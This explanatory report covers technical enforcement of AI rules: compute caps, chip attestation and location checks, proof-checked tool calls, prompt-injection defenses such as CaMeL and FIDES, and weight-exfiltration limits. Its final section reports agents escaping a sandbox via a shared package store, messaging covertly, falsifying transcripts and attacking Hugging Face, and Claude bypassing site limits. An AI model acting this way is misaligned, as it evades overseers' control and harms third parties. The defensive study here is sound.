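IT之家 also reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> could miss capable models and that relying on it had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. In that July 2026 incident, OpenAI's agents broke into a platform for sharing AI models. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup>, although it expects the change to affect its own models more than those of most other developers.

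A fixed cap also allows more capable models as training methods improve. Suppose that each year a developer needs one sixth as many operations as the year before to reach the same capability. After *t* years, a cap of *C* operations allows any model that would have taken up to 6<sup>t</sup> × *C* operations to train when the cap began.

| Time since the cap began | Operations needed to match a model that first took 10<sup>26</sup> | What a cap of 10<sup>25</sup> admits, in operations at the original efficiency |
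|---|---|---|
| Start | 10<sup>26</sup> | 10<sup>25</sup> |
| One year | 1.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| Two years | 2.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 3.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> |

If efficiency rose sixfold a year, a cap of 10<sup>25</sup> operations would stop a developer from reproducing the 10<sup>26</sup>-operation model for about 15 months. If it rose only threefold a year, the delay would be about 25 months. With sixfold gains, the regulator would have to divide the cap by 36 after two years to keep its original effect.

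Al Ramiah and colleagues anticipate this and suggest that experts revise the cap whenever a model reaches a given level of performance with less computing. The chip would then enforce a cap that people had set using capability tests. But Ansari cites research showing that small models can also be dangerous, and that a cap low enough to block them would disrupt much legitimate academic and business work.

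Some dangerous changes use very little computing. Fine-tuning, a further round of training on a finished model, typically takes less than 1% of the operations used in the original training. Gomes describes an experiment in which researchers removed a model's safeguards this way for less than 20 cents. Developers can also train a small model to reproduce much of a larger one's ability, or improve a finished model's answers by using more computing for each one. A cap on individual training runs may miss all of these.

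Operation counts still help decide which developers deserve closer examination, because very large training runs need resources that few organizations have. But Baker and colleagues emphasize that even someone who could verify a count perfectly would need a separate analysis to show that the limit served its purpose.

### What attestation establishes

Attestation lets a distant computer confirm what software a machine has loaded before trusting it with a secret. Suppose a developer wants its encrypted model to run only on approved machines. The exchange could work as follows:

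1. As the machine starts, its chip calculates a short digital fingerprint of each piece of firmware it loads.
2. The developer's server sends the machine a new random number.
3. The chip signs the fingerprints and the number with a private key installed during manufacture.
4. The server verifies the signature and compares the fingerprints with a list of approved versions.
5. If everything matches, the server sends the model's decryption key in a form that only this chip can read.

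The random number prevents anyone from reusing an old report. Making the key's release depend on the report enforces the check, because a machine with altered firmware cannot decrypt the model.

The fingerprints show which code the machine loaded, but not whether that code has flaws, whether anyone has exploited a flaw since startup, or what people are using the machine for.

Regulators would like attestation to confirm details of the work itself, such as whether a particular safety test ran and what result it produced. Ansari rates this as requiring R&D. According to Petrie and colleagues, attestation on AI chips did not yet support jobs running across several chips as of April 2025. Attestation also fails if attackers can extract the chip's secrets. Researchers have repeatedly broken the protections of Intel's SGX, a trusted execution environment, and the makers of many similar products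 do not promise protection against sophisticated physical attacks.

### Recognising what a chip is used for

Cloud companies can try to recognise a customer's work without reading the code or data, by running a classifier on the machines' power consumption, network traffic, memory traffic and processor use. Ansari reports that classifiers trained on records such as those of an MIT computing cluster identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures. This figure applies to cooperative users. No systematic test has measured accuracy when users disguise their work, and accuracy falls when a customer splits a training run between providers.

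A classifier with 95% accuracy can also raise many false alarms. For example, a provider might run 10,000 jobs, of which 100 are AI training. If the classifier is right about 95% of the jobs of each kind, it flags 95 training jobs and 495 others, so only 16% of its alarms are correct. Even a correct alarm shows only that someone is training a model, which might be for medical research or fraud.

Nvidia's attempt to discourage cryptocurrency mining shows what can happen when users have a reason to evade detection. In early 2021, Ethereum miners were buying large numbers of graphics cards that Nvidia wanted to sell to video game players. That February, the company announced that a new card, the RTX 3060, would detect Ethereum mining and run it at about half speed. Nvidia said the driver, the chip and the card's firmware authenticated one another to prevent owners from removing the limit.

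In March 2021, Nvidia accidentally released a test version of the driver that lacked the limit on mining speed in some configurations. The company withdrew it, but miners already had copies. Nvidia extended the limiter to more cards in May. Within a few months, mining programs reached about 70% of full speed on those cards, and in May 2022 the mining company NiceHash released software that it said restored full speed. Ethereum stopped using mining that September, which removed the main reason for the limiter.

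Ethereum mining was unusually easy to identify from the calculation alone. It used one public algorithm with a distinctive pattern of memory access, and games did not need that algorithm. The limiter still failed, because Nvidia made a mistake with its own driver and because the cards' owners controlled the software around the chip and could earn more by defeating the limiter. It did slow mining on many cards for about a year, which may have been worthwhile for a commercial measure.

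People who misuse AI may have stronger motives than the miners did. As with the invoice agent, the calculations they run can also be much the same as everyone else's.

### Locating a chip by signal delay

Hardware can help establish how far a chip is from a landmark server at a known location. The server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it and returns it, and the server measures how long the exchange took. Because no signal travels faster than light, that time sets an upper limit on the chip's distance from the server.

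Light travels about 300,000 kilometres per second, or 3,000 kilometres in 10 milliseconds. If a signal takes 10 milliseconds to travel from the server to the chip and back, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres from the server. If a server in Singapore receives a valid reply in this time, the chip cannot be in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, because that round trip would take about 25 milliseconds even at the speed of light.

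A slow reply proves much less, because a busy network or a slow computer could also have caused the delay. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two thirds of the speed of light, and cables seldom run straight, so the chip is usually much closer than the limit. An intermediary who relays the messages can only add to the delay, which makes the chip appear farther away. Measurements from several servers narrow down where the chip could be.

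Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen landmark servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years. The method depends on the signing key staying inside the chip. If someone copied the key to another device, the servers would measure the distance to that device instead.

This check largely avoids the semantic gap because physics connects the measured delay to distance, which is what the rule is about. But export rules are often meant to control who uses a chip as well as where it is, and the delay gives no information about the user.

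### Chip tracking in US law

US law may soon require location checks. The Chip Security Act would oblige the Commerce Department to make companies track where their exported AI chips are or keep checked inventories of them, as Faisal reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the act and two other chip bills in the annual defence bill. On 3 December 2026, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott, who had not previously signalled support, gave the last approval needed to include them, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Congress has yet to pass this year's defence bill, but it has passed one every year for more than half a century.

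The Chip Security Act as drafted allows three ways of tracking chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Companies could submit to inspections of their facilities, make formal statements about where their chips are, or use chips that signal their location, which is the only option that puts a check in the hardware.

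In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, described the requirements as "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet the requirements. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

In August 2025 Nvidia objected publicly to kill switches and backdoors in chips. Its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that they would create weaknesses for hackers and hostile states to exploit. The objection is serious for remote disablement, since anyone who obtained the authority's signing key could shut down chips around the world. It is weaker for location checks, because a chip can answer a timing request without giving anyone the power to turn it off.

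Nvidia has since accepted some tracking. On 30 November 2026, it announced that cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in AI computing would have to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for US government audits. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing that week that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China.

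Another of the three bills, the AI Overwatch Act, would address Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in data centres abroad. A location signal from such a chip would confirm that it was in the country the buyer had declared, but the authorities would need the data centre's customer records to find out who was using it.

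## Safety proofs checked by hardware

A chip can apply an exact rule, but it has no information about debts or deliveries. Some researchers think a small device could still enforce rules about them. In their designs, an AI system must submit a mathematical proof that its program or action obeys the rule, and the device checks the proof before the program runs or the action is taken. The device only checks the steps of the proof, so it doesn't have to assess the action itself. If this worked in general, designers would no longer have to choose between a check that is hard to tamper with and one that can recognise harm.

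### Proof-carrying code

The idea began as a way to run strangers' code safely at full speed. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, called it proof-carrying code. It has four steps:

1. The receiving machine's operator publishes a safety policy, for example that a program may read only certain memory addresses.
2. The supplier writes a program and a proof that it obeys the policy.
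3. The receiving machine calculates, from the program itself, the statement that the proof has to establish.
4. The machine checks the proof against that statement. If the proof is valid, the machine can run the program any number of times without further checks.

If an instruction reads the memory location eight bytes after a given address, the statement to be proved includes the condition that the program may read that location. If someone alters the program in transit, the machine calculates a different statement, and the old proof will usually fail. Necula points out in *Proof-Carrying Code* that an altered program that still passes is also safe, so the machine doesn't need to check who wrote it. The operator has to trust only the proof checker and the policy.

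Necula and Lee tried the method on packet filters, small programs that select network traffic. Each proof was checked once, which took 1 to 3 milliseconds, and the filters then ran faster than those that relied on other protections. The main difficulty was producing the proofs. The policy concerned memory, so the proofs relied on facts about the processor but not about the world outside it.

### Provable contracts for physical devices

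*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes extending the method to physical actions. A "provable contract" is a formal rule that secure hardware checks before allowing an action, and "provably compliant hardware" is a device that operates under such a contract. A DNA synthesizer would make only sequences that came with a proof of safety, and a drone would need a proof before flying. Other contracts would govern changes to the rules, for example by requiring a vote.

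An AI could write the programs and the proofs, but not the checker. The checker can be short enough for people to examine in full. One for the proof language Metamath is about 300 lines of Python. A more intelligent AI would be no better at getting a false theorem past a correct checker, because a false theorem has no valid proof.

Tegmark and Omohundro argue that safety proofs are the only path to guaranteed control of very capable AI. A computer has a finite number of states, so if no proof of a safety property exists, there must be some way to violate the property, and a hostile AI may find it. This is right in principle for a completely described computer, since someone could examine every state. But whether a DNA sequence is harmless depends on human bodies as well as on the synthesizer, so the proof must start from a description of those bodies. An incomplete description may leave a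 harmless sequence without a proof, and an incorrect one may allow a proof that a harmful sequence is safe.

Safety proofs for physical devices also depend on accurate measurements. A proof that a drone will stay away from an airport is of little use if the drone's position sensor is wrong. Tegmark and Omohundro list trustworthy sensors and proofs of tamper detection among the unsolved problems.

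### One payment with a proof

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety guarantee into three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier shows that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The verifier may give a proof or an upper limit on the probability of failure.

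Suppose the company's ledger records a debt of $1,200 to the paper supplier and no payments so far.

| Part | Content for this invoice |
|---|---|
| World model | The company owes what the ledger shows. Each order to the bank moves either nothing or the exact amount ordered, to the named account. |
| Safety specification | The total paid on an invoice never exceeds the debt. |
| Verifier | A program that checks a proof that every outcome in the model meets the specification. |

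The agent proposes to pay $1,200. According to the model, the total paid will be either zero or $1,200, and neither exceeds the debt. The proof is valid, so the device releases the payment.

If the bank then doesn't reply, the agent might send the order again. The first order may have gone through, so a second could bring the total to $2,400. The agent can't prove this won't happen, so the device blocks the second order until the bank's records show that the first one failed.

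But suppose an employee entered the debt for paper that never arrived. The ledger entry looks the same and the same proof is valid, but the money goes to someone who is not owed it. The proof establishes that the payment meets the specification if the world model is right. The semantic gap now lies between the ledger and what is actually in the storeroom. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026), which uses Lean to check a model of authorization for agents, acknowledges the same limit: Lean "does not show that an approval service records the ledger correctly".

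Dalrymple and colleagues suggest including the model's uncertainty in the guarantee. If the model's probability of being wrong at each step is at most ε, a system that is provably safe according to the model should stay safe for *n* steps with probability at least (1 − ε)<sup>n</sup>. With an error rate of one payment in 10,000, this lower bound is about 90% for 1,000 payments and 37% for 10,000. The error rate also has to hold against people who look for the model's mistakes, such as a fraudster trying to get a false entry into the ledger.

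A designer can make the model more conservative by including more possible outcomes. Dalrymple and colleagues propose this for human behaviour, which is too complex to predict exactly. The verifier would have to show that the system is safe for every human behaviour in a broad set. But if the invoice agent's model allows any ledger entry to be false, the verifier can't prove that any payment is safe, so the company can't make payments.

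### Working demonstrations

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) applies the method to an agent's tool calls. Each call must come with a proof that it will keep to a contract, and a program called the Airlock checks the proof before making the call. In the paper's example, a travel agent may commit at most €2,000, book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10, and send the customer's passport only to the consulate. The agent tries to book a hotel that pays its operator a commission. The hotel has no qualifying rating on record, so the agent has no valid proof and the booking fails. The agent then receives a planted email with instructions to send the passport to another address. The Airlock blocks this too, without having to recognise the email as an attack.

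The Airlock also requires a proof that the model allows at least one outcome for the call. Otherwise, a call that the model doesn't cover would pass automatically, because "every outcome is acceptable" is true when there are no outcomes.

Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the contract holds throughout the task, even if the agent is malicious. The theorem assumes, among other things, that the models of the tools cover everything the tools can do. The hotel ratings come from a language model that both parties have agreed to accept, so the proof establishes that a hotel has a recorded rating of at least 7 but doesn't establish that the hotel is good.

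In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) tested a simpler arrangement, in which the agent supplies no proofs. They proved in advance that a checking program applies its formal policy correctly, then ran the program on every tool call. In simulated customer service for shops, airlines and telephone companies, unguarded agents made at least 33 calls that broke the formal policy and changed records, while guarded agents made none. Guarded agents that received an explanation of each refusal completed 70.9% of their tasks, compared with 72.7% for unguarded agents.

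The formal policy covered only the parts of the written policy that a check on tool calls could enforce, so the proof gives no protection against violations of the other rules. A language model that judged the agents against the written policy found violations in 9.7% of unguarded episodes and 6.5% of guarded ones. The judge makes mistakes, so some of these may be false alarms.

In a second test, direct attacks succeeded 57.9% of the time without the guard and 5.9% with it. Success on ordinary tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%, because the policy let agents read records but not change them. On the telephone company's tasks, which required no changes to records, success stayed the same.

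Both systems run the checker as software rather than building it into a chip, and neither demonstration controls a physical device such as a drone. Ciliberto and colleagues would use attestation to confirm which version of the checker is running.

### The dispute over the world model

Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that Dalrymple and colleagues have only moved the problem, because someone still has to show that the world model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend that effort studying the threats directly, and is especially critical of the proposal for DNA synthesizers, which Hatfield-Dodds thinks would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

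Current simulations support this pessimism. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes of the life of a cell with a deliberately minimal set of genes. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, nearly all of them far more complex, and a virus may take days or years to do its harm. Simulating that harm would also require data about the body's initial state. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that without such data, even perfect knowledge of physics would not be enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic.

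Another objection is that a valid proof about a machine's design doesn't show that the machine in the laboratory matches the design. A buyer would have to rule out manufacturing defects and hidden changes, which could require repeated physical inspections.

One reply is to prove something narrower. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a synthesizer that provably cannot make certain pathogens. If those pathogens are listed, the machine can check each order against the list without a model of the human body. But biologists still have to decide what belongs on the list, and the check won't stop a dangerous sequence that isn't on it.

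Omohundro replies that engineers don't have to verify existing systems, because they can design new ones to be verifiable. Tegmark and Omohundro call for hardware that is easier to inspect, by analogy with programming practices that make software easier to verify. This is a good answer for locks, chips and some business procedures. For example, the company could install a sealed scanner that signs a record of every delivery, and require each payment proof to start from that record. A dishonest employee could then no longer invent a delivery at a keyboard, though a supplier could still send waste paper instead of the goods. The reply is weaker for toxicity, since nobody can redesign human biology to make the proof easier.

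Dalrymple and colleagues also point out that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. Explicit assumptions can still be false, but outsiders can examine the model, and a monitor can look for signs of error in it while the system runs.

They also argue that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. But a safety proof needs a model that covers every relevant outcome of every action it permits. This is much harder than predicting that one plan will work, which is all an attacker needs to do.

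### Cheaper proofs

Producing proofs, the main difficulty in 1996, has become much easier. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave language models formal specifications and asked them to write programs and prove that the programs met the specifications. The models succeeded on 27% of the problems in Lean, 44% in Verus (a system for Rust programs) and 82% in Dafny (a language designed for verification). On the easier task of only verifying Dafny programs, the success rate had risen from 68% to 96% in a year.

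This progress has already changed a research programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds work on Dalrymple's approach. ARIA had planned to pay a team to develop specialised AI for this approach. According to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), the agency cancelled that plan because it expected general-purpose models to acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway. The programme had focused on controlling physical systems, but now also covers software and hardware verification. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration was a verified firewall for connections between sites such as power stations. This is a favourable case because a firewall's specification can refer mostly to messages and cryptographic keys.

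In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark proposes using neural networks to discover algorithms, then deploying only verified programs that contain them. Hatfield-Dodds supports using verified software where it performs well, but doubts that it can match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. For those tasks, developers would still have to manage the risks of an unverified model.

A valid proof can also prove the wrong statement. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) notes that a successful check in Lean doesn't show that the agent preserved the statement its users intended. The Airlock avoids one form of this problem by generating the statement itself, but people still have to write a contract that expresses what they want.

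Proofs that take little work remove much of the old obstacle for rules about software, such as which memory a program may read, but the world model is still the main obstacle for rules about debts or disease. AI may help there too. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn models that people can analyse formally and whose errors they can measure. But *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a review of 163 works, warns that accurate predictions alone don't establish safety, because errors can also enter through observations, memory and the way a system carries out its decisions. A learned model might estimate how often the company's delivery records are false. The verifier could then limit the probability of a wrong payment, but it would need evidence from outside the ledger to show that a particular delivery took place.

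## Checks in the runtime around an AI agent

Ciliberto and colleagues' Airlock and Sankar and colleagues' verified checker both intervene when an agent makes a tool call. Most checks in the agent runtime work at this point because the tool call is the last place inside the operator's system where a program can inspect an action before it takes effect.

### The tool-call boundary

A model can only request a tool call, and the runtime decides whether to make it, as *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) explains. A check between the request and the call can refuse the call, change its arguments, hold it, or refer it to a person. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent safety, places permission gates and sandboxes at this stage. In August 2026 Anthropic added a classifier there for its own model tests. According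 to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the classifier looks for attempts to escape the test environment. When it finds one, it blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a human.

Anderson requires that a reference monitor always be invoked. The tool-call boundary meets this requirement only if the model can affect things solely through tool calls. Coding agents make this condition hard to meet, because one call may start a program that then opens files and network connections without further tool calls. The runtime records only the call to run the script, and the program's later actions happen in lower layers of the stack.

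### Sandboxes and permissions

A sandbox restricts the actions that happen below the tool call. It is an isolated environment, often a virtual machine, where the agent's programs run. The operator decides which files it contains and which network addresses those programs can reach. If the payroll file isn't in the sandbox and no connection leads to it, no script running there can open it.

Permissions restrict which calls an agent can make. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (Koch, 2026) gives the example of a purchasing agent that compares quotes and drafts orders. The company gives the agent credentials only for its purchasing systems. Before the agent creates an order, the runtime checks that the vendor is on an approved list, and a person must approve orders above €5,000. Koch points out that the approved list is much easier to enforce if the agent has only purchasing tools,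 because it then has fewer ways to place an order.

Sandboxes and permissions treat each action separately, but some harms come from a combination of permitted actions. An invoice agent, for example, may need to read the company's contracts and email suppliers. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that if a sandbox permits email, a planted instruction can still make the agent send out sensitive data in a plausible message. Schneider's rule against sending anything after reading a file would prevent this, but the agent could then hardly do its job. Information-flow control is a narrower alternative that labels data by source and secrecy and restricts where the labelled data may go.

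### CaMeL: planning before reading

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduces CaMeL, a system that uses two models, only one of which reads untrusted text. Suppose an employee asks the agent to pay an invoice that a supplier emailed this morning.

1. A privileged model reads the employee's request but not the email. It writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python: find the email, extract the amount, look up the supplier's account in the company's register, and pay.
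2. An interpreter, an ordinary program, runs the plan. When the plan calls for the amount, the interpreter gives the email to a quarantined model, which has no tools.
3. The interpreter stores the amount with tags that record where it came from and who may read it.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter tests the tags against a policy. The policy might require the account number to come from the register and not from an email.

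If the email contains the instruction "pay this other account instead", only the quarantined model reads it. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that the planted text can't carry instructions back to the privileged model and can only change the value of a variable. The attacker could inflate the amount but couldn't add a step to the plan.

On AgentDojo, the benchmark of planted instructions that Hempel and colleagues also used, an agent with CaMeL completed 77% of ordinary tasks, compared with 84% without it. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL as eliminating nearly all of the benchmark's attacks. The protection depends on the policies that people write for each tool. It also doesn't establish that the amount on an invoice is right, because that amount is only the supplier's claim.

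### FIDES: labels on everything the agent reads

Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built FIDES, a system that lets the agent revise its plan as it works. Each piece of data has an integrity label, which is "trusted" or "untrusted", and a confidentiality label, which lists who may read it. Data derived from several sources takes on the restrictions of all of them. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one contract, and Ben, Carla and Dan may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both. If either contract is untrusted, so is the summary.

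The runtime then applies two rules to tool calls. A call with serious consequences goes ahead only if the request and its arguments come from trusted data. A call that sends information goes ahead only if every recipient is allowed to read that information.

These rules soon stop most work when applied to an ordinary agent. Nobody can reliably tell which parts of a conversation influenced a model's next request, so a single untrusted email makes every later request untrusted. FIDES avoids this by keeping the email out of the conversation. It stores the text in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name, which the model can pass to a tool without reading the text.

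When the plan depends on what the email contains, the planning model can ask a quarantined model a question and restrict the answer to, say, yes or no. Such an answer carries at most one bit, which is too little for a planted instruction, so a company may choose to let the agent act on it. But the answer can still be false. For example, a forged invoice may produce a "yes" when the question is whether the invoice matches an order.

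Costa and colleagues tested the design on AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks, using GPT-4o. Without the two rules, attacks succeeded 152 times against a basic agent and 21 times against FIDES. With the rules, no attack succeeded against either agent. The rules therefore provided the security, and the variables let the agent complete more tasks under those rules. The table gives the share of tasks completed when there was no attack.

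| Setting | Basic agent, no rules | Basic agent with rules | FIDES with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack messaging | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |
| Average of the four | 84.3% | 41.9% | 50.0% |

The paper's headline figure, that FIDES completes 8% more tasks than a basic agent, compares the last two columns. FIDES's completion rate was 34 percentage points lower than that of an agent under no rules. A stronger model reduced this loss. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%, partly because o1 made better use of the variables.

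A better model can't recover all the lost tasks, because the rules are meant to block some of them. Many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, for instance to schedule a payment. Once the agent reads the file, the runtime treats the conversation as untrusted and refuses the payment. Paying an invoice similarly involves reading a document and acting on what it says.

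Another reason every attack failed is that the researchers marked a type of data as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it. A company doesn't know in advance where attackers will plant instructions, so it has to distrust more of its data and block more work, or risk missing an attack.

Costa and colleagues prove that, if the labels are right, their tracking prevents secret data from flowing directly to places outsiders can observe. The proof doesn't cover what an outsider could infer from the agent's choice of tools or its timing. To cover the choice of tools, the system would have to forbid almost every externally visible call after the agent had read a secret, which Costa and colleagues consider too restrictive. Planted text can also spoil a result without breaking either rule, for example by causing the quarantined model to return an empty summary.

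### Newer systems

Later designs try to let the agent complete more of the tasks that earlier checks blocked, or to cover more kinds of action. FIDES blocks any action its labels can't justify, while Hempel and colleagues' monitor sends such actions to its oracle for a second check. On AgentDojo, this prevented almost no ordinary tasks but let a few attacks through.

CaMeL applies its policies at each tool call, but its plan is a program that exists before any untrusted data arrives. *CaMeLoT*, from September 2026, uses this property by adding temporal logic, a notation for rules about the order of events, so that a verifier can examine the plan before it runs. The verifier can handle liveness rules, which require something to happen eventually, such as an audit log entry after each payment. No monitor that works by halting the program can enforce such rules. *Operationalizing CaMeL* had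 warned that several Python features make this kind of analysis difficult, and recommended a language with security labels built into its types.

*Flowsh* (November 2026) applies information-flow control to the shell, the program that runs typed commands. Tool-call checks are weakest there because one command can start a chain of programs that pass data to one another.

### Four tests for a runtime rule

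Koch offers four tests, drawing partly on Schneider's work, for whether a rule belongs at the tool-call boundary. A rule belongs there if the runtime can observe the event before it happens, the rule is definite enough for a program to apply, the business can tolerate the interruption, and a later review would come too late. The tests apply to some of the invoice agent's rules as follows.

| Rule | Observable beforehand | Determinate | Tolerable to interrupt | Too late to fix afterwards |
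|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay only approved suppliers | Yes, the call names the payee | Yes | Yes, a clerk can add a missing supplier | Often, since the money may be gone |
| Get approval above €5,000 | Yes, the call gives the amount | Yes | Yes, if large payments are rare | Often |
| Choose suppliers fairly | Only in part | No | Yes | No, an auditor can review the choices |
| Pay only for goods that arrived | Only if delivery records reach the runtime | Yes | Yes | Often |

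Koch rates the approved list and the approval threshold as highly enforceable at runtime but rates fair supplier ranking low. For fairness, Koch recommends careful design of the ranking method, periodic audits, and human review of exceptions. The tests are a guide for design reviews, and Koch has not tried them on deployed agents.

The runtime can apply a rule only if the rule passes the tests for observability and determinacy. The other two tests show whether the rule is worth applying there. "Pay only for goods that arrived" fails only the observability test, so it would be a good candidate if someone connected the warehouse's records to the runtime. Better records wouldn't make a fairness rule a good candidate, because people disagree about what fairness requires.

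### Limits on outgoing data

A rule against model theft can pass all four tests if the designer rewrites it in terms of bytes. An AI company wants to keep anyone, including its own agents, from copying a model's weights to an outside computer. The network can't reliably recognise weights, since a thief can encrypt them. But a large model's weights fill an unusually large file, so limiting the rate of outgoing data also limits how fast a thief can copy them out.

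The time needed is the size of the file divided by the rate. The table assumes the limit covers all routes out of the protected machines.

| Outgoing limit | 1 terabyte of weights | The same weights compressed to a quarter | A 1-kilobyte customer record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 megabytes per second | 28 hours | 7 hours | 0.0001 seconds |
| 100 kilobytes per second | 116 days | 29 days | 0.01 seconds |

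The lower limit still leaves enough bandwidth for ordinary service. At roughly four bytes of text per token, 100 kilobytes per second carries 25,000 tokens a second, enough for 500 people receiving 50 tokens a second each. Greenblatt argued in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024) that a company might even cap the total data leaving its model servers, so that an attacker in full control of them could not get the weights out, while still serving customers.

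Anthropic introduced bandwidth limits of this kind in May 2025, together with its ASL-3 security measures. The company's announcement, quoted by thezvi in *Claude 4 You*, says these measures "make it harder to steal model weights". Anthropic called the bandwidth limits preliminary at the time and expected to tighten them. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI used a related control, blocking outgoing connections unless someone had explicitly approved them, which restricts where data goes rather than how fast.

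A rate limit only delays a theft, so someone has to notice it before it finishes. If ten groups of servers each have their own limit of 100 kilobytes per second, a thief who controls all of them needs less than 12 days to copy the full terabyte. The limit also doesn't prevent someone from stealing a disk, or protect a small model of a few gigabytes. As the last column shows, short data such as a password, a customer's record or a fraudulent payment order still passes in a fraction of a second.

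### When a permitted call has a forbidden effect

The largest known failure of an agent sandbox began with short messages. In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity evaluation with tens of thousands of agents. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet, but they could install software packages from a store inside its network. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used this store to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents later took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

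According to METR, the agents needed only the permissions for installing packages to leave messages, because the store's makers had not designed it to keep different users' activity apart. The sandbox permitted requests to the store, and none of the events it controlled corresponded to the rule that agents must work alone. Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973) had described how programs that share a resource can communicate through the traces they leave in it, even if nobody built the resource for that purpose.

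The sandbox blocked the agents' own internet connections but let them contact the store, which had a connection for downloading packages. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents exploited previously unknown flaws to make the store send internet requests for them. This made the store a confused deputy, a program that is tricked into using its wider powers on behalf of a less privileged one.

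A team at OpenAI noticed messages and forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who dealt with an outage of the store in early July didn't know what the messages meant. They had the store rebuilt, which fixed known flaws, removed exposed credentials and happened to erase the messages. The rebuild left the shared space in place, and by 8 July agents were communicating through it again.

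METR also found that some agents had interfered with the runtime's records. In at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, the record of a tool call did not match what had run. METR saw only small trials of this technique but could not rule out more extensive use. A monitor that relied on those transcripts would have checked the wrong events, so the runtime's log needs the same protection from the agent as the check itself.

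OpenAI ran the evaluation without several of its other safeguards, namely the classifiers and automatic review that it uses in its products and the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. Based on a retrospective test, OpenAI estimates that its current reasoning monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. METR's investigation did not cover how well the safeguards or the repairs worked.

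Since the incident, OpenAI has been building more isolated sandboxes and has added network controls so that compromising one service is not enough to reach the internet. It now requires reasoning monitors for all reinforcement learning training and all evaluations in which its more capable models use tools. After the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The network controls strengthen the existing boundary, and the monitors add information it lacks, such as the agent's stated reason for a request to a package store, which can help in judging the request.

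Anthropic's agents caused less damage, but they acted on real websites. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour by its model Claude: exploiting a basic flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form it should not have, working around a restriction on data that required a token or a fee, and getting around limits in its own tool for fetching web pages. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and considered these cases much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it had reported in July and September.

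Submitting a web form is the clearest example of a permitted call with a forbidden effect. An agent that can use websites must be able to submit forms, and a practice form and a real one may produce the same sort of request. They differ in what the receiving organization does with them. A guard model may not predict this well either. Koch cites the WebGuard test, in which leading models predicted the outcomes of web actions with less than 60% accuracy and, without special safeguards, recognised fewer than 60% of the high-risk ones.

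Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. This stricter rule blocks all submissions, harmful or harmless, which a company can accept in a test but not in a product whose purpose is to use the web.

For narrower jobs, designers can change the tool instead. For example, the invoice agent's payment tool could accept only an invoice number and look up the account and amount in the company's ledger. The agent then can't request a payment to anyone else, much as a parameterised query stops a visitor's text from running as a database command. Designers can't restrict a web browser this way, because what a click does depends on the website that receives it.

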